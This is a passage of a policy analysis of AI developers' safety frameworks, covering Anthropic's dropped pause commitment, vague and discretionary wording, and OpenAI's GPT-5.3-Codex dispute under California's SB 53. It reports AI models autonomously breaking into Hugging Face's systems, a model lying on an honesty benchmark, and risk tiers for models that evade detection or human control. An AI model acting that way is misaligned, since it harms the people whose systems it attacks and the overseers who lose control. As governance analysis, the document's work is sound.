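Version 3.0 also introduced two kinds of document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes the dangers of Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff can use, along with the protections in place and the company's reasons for going ahead. If Anthropic thinks the risk across the industry is high and goes ahead partly because rivals are doing the same, it must explain the comparison and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that are not "hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to grade its own progress publicly.

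The old pause commitment barred a company from creating or releasing a model in certain circumstances, while the Risk Report requirement only bars it from doing so without publishing an explanation. Publicity could still deter a reckless release. But Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending a release would cause the same reaction as breaking a commitment to pause.

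Outside checks on the reports are limited. Anthropic must obtain an external review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that a reader could not assess its conclusions. Some internal checks have already narrowed. In Version 3.0, Anthropic promised unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, but since July it has had to give them to only 200 employees, with lightly redacted copies for the rest. Anthropic explained that some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

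The roadmap has had some results. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons, and one goal was to build an internal method that worked at least as well as all the participants. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal with an automated system on October 6, almost three months early. By its own account, Anthropic can meet an ambitious target without a threat to stop development. A harder test would be a goal it could reach only by delaying a profitable model.

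### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment

#### Competition

Anthropic mainly argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The history of the exceptions supports this explanation, since both major rewrites made Anthropic's obligations depend more on its rivals.

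But the policy also says that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", and version 2 already had an exception for it. One reason not to rely on that exception, which Williams and Freund note, is that it would have given Anthropic a motive to understate its own contribution to the danger. Another is that the exception was of little use to a company in the lead, since no rival's conduct would excuse Anthropic from stopping if it reached a threshold well before anyone else. Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's models clearly at the frontier by early 2026.

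#### The lack of matching rules

A pause would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage if the law made its rivals pause too. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0, complained that governments had moved slowly and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. SB 53 could not make rivals pause because it sets no level of safety. The EU's code of practice commits its signatories to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, but each developer judges that for itself.

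This helps explain the decision, but not its timing. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the prospects for strong global rules had long been known to be poor. Williams and Freund argue that if collective action really is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Its chief executive, Amodei, has since done more of this. In November 2026, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems may improve their successors.

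One of these proposals gives a rough idea of how much the lack of matching rules matters. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. Trials tend to start small, so competition may not explain the whole difference.

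#### An impractical rule

Anthropic also says that the old rule worked poorly because it relied on tests to show when a model had become dangerous, and the results were often ambiguous. Once its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not establish that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished.

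The safeguards for higher levels looked even harder to achieve. The research organisation RAND says its highest standard for protecting model weights is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky thought the only plausible ways to protect against state-backed attackers in time were to pause development, potentially for years, or to put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

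According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that the rule gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. This is the incentive argument without a regulator. People may become reluctant to conclude that something is dangerous if the conclusion would hurt them, whether through a court or through their own policy.

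The dates fit this explanation well. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of its junior researchers, but that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Version 3.0, released two weeks later, removed both the threshold and the obligation. Anthropic had already promised a similar report for each more capable model and published one for Opus 4.6, so it was not avoiding that work. But its models were getting close to the levels where the old policy would become burdensome.

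A rule can look impractical because it is badly designed or because the firm does not want the burden of following it. The dates support both readings. The company followed the policy when it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards, which it says it did at reasonable cost, so the rule was workable until following it became more burdensome.

#### Legal exposure

The documents contain little evidence that SB 53 led Anthropic to remove the pause commitment from its voluntary policy, even though Version 3.0 took effect less than eight weeks after the Act did. Anthropic's announcement does not mention liability, but a company would be unlikely to disclose such a motive. More importantly, Anthropic had already published a separate framework to comply with the Act, so removing the pause commitment did not obviously reduce its exposure under SB 53. The commitment could still have mattered in a case about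 misleading statements.

Anthropic had also loosened its policy when no American law enforced it. In October 2024, shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the company reported four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of its first policy, including finishing a set of tests three days late. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility, and the new version required full assessments every six months instead of every three, to avoid rushed work. Critics expect legal penalties to make firms loosen their commitments, and embarrassment and inconvenience were enough to make Anthropic do so even though nobody could fine it for the delay.

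The evidence therefore best fits a combination of competition and rising cost. Firms found the cost harder to accept because their rivals weren't bound by rules. There is little sign that legal exposure played a large part.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic followed its amendment procedure and changed the rule before any model had triggered a pause, so it did not breach the text. Many critics think compliance with the text is not what matters. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company against later changes of mind. When a commenter doubted that the policy made clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger later explained that he was describing what the conditions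 were, not claiming that they would never change.

Some readers had expected this. A comment in the online discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, written before the change, called the company's presentation of the policy misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause and Anthropic was unlikely to make one. Williams and Freund also thought a pause was unlikely, which is partly why they worried less than others about losing the commitment. On balance, they prefer an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep.

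If they are right, version 3.0 is more accurate as well as weaker. But that would also mean the earlier text was inaccurate for more than two years, while it helped Anthropic recruit staff and win the trust of people worried about AI. The FTC holds sellers responsible for false but reasonable readings of their claims. By that standard, the critics have a good argument about how Anthropic presented the policy, whether or not it was right to change it. A real deception case would be much harder, because the FTC would have to show that the pause commitment was material.

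Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next model to allow more work on security and alignment. Amodei announced the delay, of at least six weeks, on November 30, 2026. Nolan reports that no incident prompted it, that it could last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, and that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants to slow it down.

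The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes hold back without a rule requiring it and without waiting for its rivals to do the same, but not that it would have accepted the much longer pause Karnofsky feared. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, and it is debatable whether six weeks qualifies. Under the old policy, Anthropic would also have judged its own safeguards, but outsiders could have compared its decision to resume with a published commitment not to train without adequate ones.

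## Promising in vaguer words

Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published commitments only if they can tell what the commitments mean. A firm that fears a provable breach can therefore make much the same promise in vaguer words instead of promising less. How well this protects the firm depends on the kind of vagueness.

### Four kinds of imprecise wording

Suppose a framework contains this promise: "Before we release a model, an outside laboratory will spend 14 days testing whether it can help make biological weapons." To prove a breach, the state needs little more than the release date and the laboratory's records. The developer could blur the promise in four ways:

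- Vague wording has no sharp boundary. Nobody can say how many days make a test "thorough", although one hour is plainly too few.
- Ambiguous wording has two or more distinct meanings, each of which may be quite exact.
- General wording covers many possibilities but leaves no doubt about what they are.
- Discretionary wording lets the firm decide whether to act.

| Kind | Rewritten promise | What the state would have to prove |
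|---|---|---|
| Vague | "Before we release a model, an outside laboratory will thoroughly test whether it can help make biological weapons." | That the test fell short of any sensible idea of "thorough", probably through expert witnesses |
| Ambiguous | "Before release, an outside laboratory will spend 14 days testing new models and updates that affect biological capabilities." | That the last four words describe only the updates, so that every new model needed a test |
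| General | "Before we release a model, someone outside the company will test it for a dangerous capability." | That no outsider tested the model for any dangerous capability |
| Discretionary | "Before we release a model, an outside laboratory will spend 14 days testing it if we consider this appropriate." | That the developer thought a test appropriate and skipped it, or never considered the question |

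The general version is clear and about as easy to enforce as the original, but it requires less. The discretionary version is also easy to understand, but a breach depends on what executives were thinking, so the state would need their emails or a witness to prove it. Vague wording still covers extreme cases such as the one-hour test. Ambiguous wording is more of a gamble for the firm, because the whole case can depend on which meaning a court adopts.

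Real sentences often mix these. "We may conduct appropriate testing" is discretionary because of "may" and vague because of "appropriate".

### The wording of privacy policies

In *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation* (2016), Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues measured vagueness in privacy policies by looking for words such as "may", "certain" and "as needed". They asked people to choose the vaguer statement in each of a series of pairs, used the answers to score the words and their combinations, and rated whole policies with those scores. They then compared policies that companies had written freely with notices shaped by regulation, including those on the standard form that federal regulators designed for banks. The notices on the banks' form were less vague.

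That form supplies most of the wording. A bank fills in a table showing whether it shares data for each of several purposes and whether customers can stop the sharing. The finding therefore supports the idea that a law can produce clear text by prescribing the wording. SB 53 prescribes only topics, which leaves developers as free to choose their words as the unregulated websites were.

*Privacy Policies over Time* (2021), a much larger study by Amos, Acar and colleagues, analyzed 1,071,488 English-language policies from the Internet Archive, covering more than 130,000 websites and two decades. The policies doubled in length, and their median reading level rose by one school grade. The researchers compared the tracking terms in the policies with earlier measurements of what websites did, and found that policies had consistently failed to disclose common tracking technologies.

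These trends coincided with the FTC's enforcement of privacy policies, but they do not show that enforcement made the wording vaguer. A long and difficult policy can be very specific, and the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, required companies to explain more. Online advertising also became much more complicated during this period. Neither study isolates how a firm's wording changes when an authority starts punishing the firm for broken promises.

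### How far vague wording protects a firm

Vague wording protects firms less under deception law than one might expect. A seller is liable for any reasonable but false reading of its claim, and the Eli Lilly case suggests that general assurances can create legal duties. A company that replaces "we encrypt your records" with "we protect your records" might even take on a broader duty, because the new promise is not limited to encryption.

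The main protection for vague claims is the doctrine of puffery, which excuses exaggeration and opinion that no reasonable buyer would rely on. "We are the world's most responsible AI company" is probably puffery, since nobody could prove it true or false, while "We test every model" is not. "Our safeguards are robust" is somewhere in between, because a hospital choosing a model might take it to mean that the safeguards had survived serious attempts to defeat them. A firm that makes its promises vague enough to count as puffery is fairly safe from the FTC, but attentive customers will not give it much credit for them.

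A court has to settle what a firm's self-written rule required before it can decide whether the firm complied. Two legal principles conflict here. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the state. But they also hesitate to penalise people who lacked fair warning, which would favour the developer. SB 53's instruction to construe the Act liberally does not obviously extend to documents that companies write under it. The first principle seems the better fit, because a developer is badly placed to complain that it lacked warning of what its own text meant, but SB 53 does not settle the matter.

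### How definite safety frameworks are

The most detailed assessment of frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. The team scored twelve companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which they drew from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

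Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI scored 16%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

These totals reflect missing topics as well as vague wording. They also don't measure safety, since the researchers scored what the documents promise, and a company can have good practices that it does not publish. Some of the individual results are more useful for judging vagueness. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept in terms that an outsider could check. Most relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable", and most used discretionary wording about pausing development.

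Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, which allowed them to compare old and new wording:

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | What the company "would" do | What it "may" do | More discretion |
| xAI | Notify law enforcement "immediately" | "we may notify" | More discretion |
| Google DeepMind | AI that substantially accelerates AI research, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Vaguer |
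| Google DeepMind | A safety case "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" | More discretion |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" | More general |

xAI's move from "would" to "may" ran through much of its document, and it also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The earlier version was a draft, however, so xAI was partly deciding how much of an opening offer to keep.

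Google DeepMind's "2x" was only an example, but it made clear that the threshold applied if AI doubled the pace of research. Without the example, the company could argue that a doubling is not substantial. The change of baseline may matter even more. The old baseline, 2020 to 2024, was fixed, but "historical rates" could come to include years in which AI was already speeding up research, which would make any further acceleration look smaller.

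Both companies made these changes before SB 53 took effect, so its penalties could have influenced the companies only if they were preparing in case it passed. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification from either company for the changes.

Outsiders can sometimes tell when a vaguely worded commitment applies. In its framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Google updated its Deep Think system in February 2026. The updated system scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which is a material increase on any sensible view. Google at first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had conducted more evaluations. The disagreement was mainly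 about what Google had done, so a sharper definition of "material" would not have resolved it. Gallagher's article presents the views of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' policies.

#### What OpenAI's framework requires

Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined OpenAI's framework sentence by sentence in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They sorted its statements by whether they demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action, and compared the dangers it covers with a large catalogue of AI risks. They concluded that the framework calls for evaluation of only a small minority of those risks and allows OpenAI's chief executive to deploy models with very dangerous capabilities.

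OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model that reaches the "High" threshold in a field such as cybersecurity. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards meet that standard. But the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks", and can decide without the group. The company lists possible safeguards in an appendix but warns against treating them as a definitive checklist. It will bring in outsiders to test a model's capabilities if it thinks deeper testing is warranted, and then only "when available and feasible".

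The title slightly overstates the case. The framework does contain firm requirements, such as running a set of automated tests on every covered model before deployment, and OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision. But the most important requirements depend on a judgment about what is sufficient, and the people who decide that work for the company that wants to release the model.

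It is also unclear how these parts fit together. If a chief executive knowingly released a model with inadequate safeguards, the state could point to the word "must", and OpenAI to the power to accept residual risks. An enforcer would have to establish which provision prevails before it could prove a breach.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a dispute over one line of the same framework became the first public test of how much protection unclear wording gives. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but could not rule it out.

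For each threshold, the framework has a table with a risk column and a safeguards column. OpenAI describes two dangers in the risk column for High cybersecurity. The first is that attackers might use a model to automate cyberattacks. The second is that a model that could get past OpenAI's own technical controls might, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

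The safeguards column requires protection against misuse "for external deployment" and against misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, "for large-scale internal deployment". It does not mention autonomy.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had triggered the misalignment requirement by treating the model as High, and did not appear to have met it. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI rejected this interpretation and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. In the system card, OpenAI had called the wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

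#### Whether the text supports each reading

Read on its own, the safeguard line supports the Midas Project. It begins with "Require" and has one condition, large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI evidently knew how to add conditions to this column, because it limited the misuse line to external deployment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text did not look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, and reported that the researcher Steven Adler had investigated OpenAI's explanations and found them unconvincing.

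OpenAI's reading fits the table as a whole better. The misalignment safeguards evidently respond to the second danger in the risk column, which requires autonomy. A company would have little reason to guard against a model escaping its control if the model could not act for long without direction. The column's heading also calls its contents "guidelines", although the word "Require" makes it hard to treat them as optional.

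Another part of the framework could support either side. In a separate table on capabilities that need more research, OpenAI's "potential response" to long-range autonomy is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked field. This could mean that a model needs the report if it is both autonomous and High, or that every High model needs one as a precaution against autonomy. On the second reading, the requirement would have covered models that were High only in biology.

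The best evidence is probably in the framework's appendix on misaligned models, where OpenAI lists several claims it could establish to show that it has dealt with the risk. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". Others are that the model reliably follows human values or instructions, and that people and monitoring systems would catch harmful actions. This suggests that showing a model lacks autonomy is one way to satisfy the requirement, rather than a reason the requirement doesn't apply.

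On that view, the Midas Project was right that the requirement applied, and OpenAI was right that a model without long-range autonomy did not need further safeguards. The disagreement still matters in practice, because if the requirement applied, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked this autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, the requirement began only once the model had it, so the company benefited from any uncertainty.

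Before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online post from outside the company, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but added "probably". The Midas Project's interpretation was therefore natural, and OpenAI did not invent the doubt to excuse its release.

#### Whether the model was autonomous

OpenAI's reading depended on long-range autonomy, a capability for which it had no robust tests or threshold. It used substitute tests instead, such as a benchmark of tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on these tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

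The evidence in the system card is mixed. In simulated networks, the model completed 80% of the attack scenarios, up from about 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government centre saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the realistic multi-stage scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security laboratory.

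Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI broke its framework even on OpenAI's own reading of it, because the company could not rule out autonomy. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity for the same kind of reason. The comparison is good, but it does not prove a breach, because the framework has no general rule requiring OpenAI to assume a capability it cannot rule out.

If the requirement did apply, OpenAI would have had trouble meeting it in any other way. It monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment. It said, however, that the monitoring suggested a low tendency towards misalignment. OpenAI might also have argued that its internal use was not "large-scale", a phrase the framework leaves vague, but the system card describes a large monitoring system that covered internal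 use across the company.

#### What the ambiguity was worth

OpenAI published its interpretation in the system card and left the framework's text unchanged. If the safeguards always depended on autonomy, this was a clarification. Otherwise, OpenAI added a condition to its own rule on the day it would have had to follow it. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify a material modification to its framework, but a developer that reinterprets its framework can argue that it has not modified it.

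Vague wording would protect OpenAI less under deception law. OpenAI conceded that its wording "could give the impression" that the safeguards were mandatory. The FTC could find that wording deceptive, whatever OpenAI meant, if the impression was likely to affect customers' choices. Under California's ban on misleading statements, OpenAI could argue that its statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

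The state's attorney general declined to tell Nolan whether there was an investigation. OpenAI had already released the model. Its critics could not point to an undisputed breach, even though the sentence they relied on was fairly clear for a safety framework.

The episode also shows how a dispute over wording can lead to a weaker promise. OpenAI proposes writing the autonomy condition into the framework, which would make the rule clearer and narrower. Mowshowitz wants OpenAI held to its commitments, but he complains that SB 53 punishes the company for making good ones and for being honest about not meeting them. A competitor that had never promised misalignment safeguards could have released the same model without this dispute.

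### The wording of the "Critical" threshold

By July 2026, OpenAI could no longer rely on the same reply. Two of its models had worked independently for days while breaking into Hugging Face's systems, which looked very much like long-range autonomy. Critics asked again about the misalignment safeguards, and whether the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest threshold (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*).

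A model can qualify as Critical in cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- With the help of tools, it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, without human intervention. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a novel cyberattack from start to finish against well-defended targets.

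Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models crossed the threshold on a plain reading. But he acknowledged a doubt about "all severity levels". If the phrase requires the most serious kind of exploit, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system, the attack might not have demonstrated it. One incident would also be weak evidence that a model could break into "many" critical systems.

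Those doubts concern only the first route. The second has no severity requirement, and OpenAI gives attacks involving "novel zero-days" in the risk column as an example of novel cyber operations. The models had used previously unknown flaws. The critics' case is therefore stronger under the second route, although OpenAI could still dispute whether the targets were "hardened", its word for well-defended, and whether the models had acted on a broad goal alone. The company did not tell Nolan whether it thought the models had met the definition, but said it was conducting a thorough review.

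The consequence of crossing the threshold is also not entirely clear. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this would let OpenAI resume once it had written them down. Elsewhere, however, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during the development of a Critical model, so specifying them would not be enough. The promise also does not make clear whether "development" means all work on the model, only training that makes it more capable, or work on its successors too.

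OpenAI soon had to apply this wording to another model, the upcoming Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, it disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It presented this as separate from the Hugging Face incident. It had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Many other tasks involving Astra remained paused until they could move to more secure systems, but some training and testing continued under the company's strictest controls.

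This response was costly and in some respects broader than the framework required, since it also affected other models, but it was not a complete halt. Whether it fulfilled the promise depends on whether a model that "may" be Critical counts as Critical, and on what work counts as "development". In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, it still said it would make the update.

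### When loose wording is justified

Companies have good reason for some of this imprecision, because they are writing thresholds for abilities that no model has yet shown and choosing tests that may be useless a year later. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may be pragmatic while the technical questions remain open. Gallagher cites a related argument from the policy writer Dean Ball that the lack of prescribed standards in SB 53 is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones.

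An exact number can also give a false sense of security. xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying the threshold did not apply to coding models. A later xAI model scored 49%. Nothing shows that xAI aimed for that result, but a firm facing a sharp cut-off has an obvious reason to lower its score just enough to pass. A vaguer promise not to release "seriously dishonest" models would be harder to enforce, but also harder to meet by lowering a test score without making the model more honest.

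This defence is much stronger for vague thresholds than for ambiguous duties. OpenAI could not have precisely defined long-range autonomy when nobody had a good test for it, and a made-up number might have been worse than an honest description. But it needed no new science to decide whether its misalignment safeguards depended on autonomy, and one extra clause in 2025 would have prevented the argument.

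Discretion is harder to judge. Someone has to weigh uncertain results, and a rule that removed all judgment would sometimes block a safe model or release a dangerous one. But a company that can't specify the decision in advance can still specify who makes it and what evidence they must see. Stelling and colleagues' scores for different parts of the frameworks suggest that many companies have not tried very hard to do this. Combining the best practice from every company would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, where the science is least settled. It would score 75% on governance, which includes who decides and who checks the decision, yet the median company scored 20% there.

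## Separate documents for the law and for the public

A firm can avoid weakening or blurring its public policy if the law lets it publish a second one. It can keep the ambitious policy as a voluntary document and write a separate document to comply with the statute. Anthropic did this on December 19, 2025, when it published its Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026.

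Both companies kept their older policies. Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect its view of best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Companies have ordinary reasons to keep two documents. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by casualties and dollars of damage, while Anthropic uses the term in its voluntary policy for dangers such as threats to human existence. Anthropic wants to keep that policy focused on the risks it prioritises most, not "expand it to address every obligation we face". OpenAI's new document also has to satisfy the EU's code of practice. Neither company said in its announcement that it wanted to keep its voluntary promises out of the California Attorney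 General's reach.

### Which document binds

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own "framework". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under the Act, and Anthropic has likewise designated its own compliance document. If the developer's designation determines which document counts as the framework, California can penalise departures from these compliance documents but not from the companies' voluntary policies.

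The Attorney General could argue that it does not. The Act defines a framework by its content, and the voluntary policies largely fit the definition. Some of the companies' wording would support this argument. OpenAI writes that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", and its compliance document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI governs deployment. Anthropic writes that its voluntary policy "may serve some regulatory requirements".

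The companies would reply that the Act requires one framework, that they have identified it, and that a firm should know in advance which promises it can be penalized for breaking. They probably have the better argument about the voluntary policies as a whole. The state seems to have a stronger case on the appendix, because OpenAI relies on it to complete the compliance document.

The distinction has already changed what critics can allege. In the February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had no separate compliance document, so the Midas Project could present a departure from the Preparedness Framework as a violation of SB 53. In July, experts told Nolan that OpenAI's internal policy may have required it to pause development of the models that broke into Hugging Face. By then, OpenAI could have answered that the policy was no longer enforceable under SB 53.

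#### The voluntary policy under deception law

The law can still apply to a policy that a company calls voluntary. For example, websites had chosen to post most of the early privacy policies that the FTC enforced. Calling a policy voluntary means that nobody forced the company to make the promise, which doesn't imply that the company might break it. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to a developer's public statements in general, including those in a voluntary policy.

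A company also could not safely advertise its strict policy while following only the lenient one. In the Sears case, the FTC did not accept that an accurate account in a long licence agreement corrected a misleading invitation. Customers would be even less likely to look in a compliance document on a separate website.

States have similar powers under their own consumer laws. In an August letter about the Hugging Face intrusion, a group of state attorneys general (2026) warned OpenAI that it may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. A state case over a broken safety promise would generally face the same materiality problem as an FTC case.

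A company can still withdraw a voluntary promise openly. If the voluntary policy is not its statutory framework, SB 53 does not require it to publish and justify the change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic's voluntary policy contains the firmer promises, while its compliance document covers more dangers:

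| Subject | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Which is stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks, manipulation, sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | The compliance document is broader, but only the voluntary policy has a threshold for automated research |
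| Safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Risk tiers that, according to Gallagher, do not trigger any binding safeguards | Protection at least as strong as the current ASL-3 safeguards, whatever competitors do | Voluntary policy |
| Notice of material changes | A changelog with justifications within 30 days | The new text by the day it takes effect, with a record of the differences | Voluntary policy |

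The second row matters most for safety. Under the voluntary policy, Anthropic's safeguards must include software that screens conversations at least as robustly as the company's first version did. The company also promises to place controls on customers who are exempt from the screening and to pay outsiders who find ways around it. The details may change, but an investigator would have specific commitments to compare with the company's conduct.

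Gallagher, a critic, calls the compliance document "significantly thinner", though Anthropic may have revised it since. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions from its portal, so readers can't easily determine what those versions required or check the changelog against them. By contrast, Anthropic lists every version of its voluntary policy back to September 2023 on a public page.

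The voluntary policy also calls for Anthropic to hire a third party about once a year to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. SB 53 does not require such a review for the compliance document. The review covers only procedure, so it would not establish whether the safeguards worked.

In the first row, by contrast, the compliance document covers more than the voluntary policy. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, without explaining why. Anthropic's page about voluntary commitments says that the compliance document covers all of these. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes them, so it would be harder for Anthropic to drop them from the document it wrote for the state.

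### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI describes its compliance document as designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". In some places it does ask less of the company than the Preparedness Framework:

| Subject | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework | Which is stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that can attack many well-defended systems unaided | Tier 3: no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable | Critical: OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Voluntary policy |
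| A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | No special exception | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, subject to conditions | Compliance document, on paper |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | No matching risk category, according to the Midas Project | Compliance document |

Tier 3 and Critical are defined almost identically for cyberattacks, so the first row directly compares what OpenAI has to do under each document when a model reaches the same level of ability. In the compliance document, a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development". This implies that OpenAI might not approve other models, but the document does not say that work on them would stop. The halt that critics discussed after the Hugging Face attack is therefore promised only in the public document, which the state probably cannot enforce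 directly.

The advantage in the second row is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable and could consider its rivals' behaviour in deciding. But it would have to defend that as a judgment about risk, without a clause that expressly allows it.

The compliance document divides loss-of-control risk into tiers. At Tier 1, a model can complete complex tasks but deceives people only in narrow tests that prompt it to do so. At Tier 2, it does the work of an expert and can reliably escape detection by many kinds of test. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

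At both companies, the voluntary policies are stricter about what the company must do when a model becomes dangerous, but the compliance documents cover some dangers that the voluntary policies leave out. SB 53 would tend to produce this result, because it specifies which subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer choose the safeguards.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project soon accused OpenAI of breaking the promises in its new compliance document. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, September 2026) reported the group's allegation that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times, when it released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

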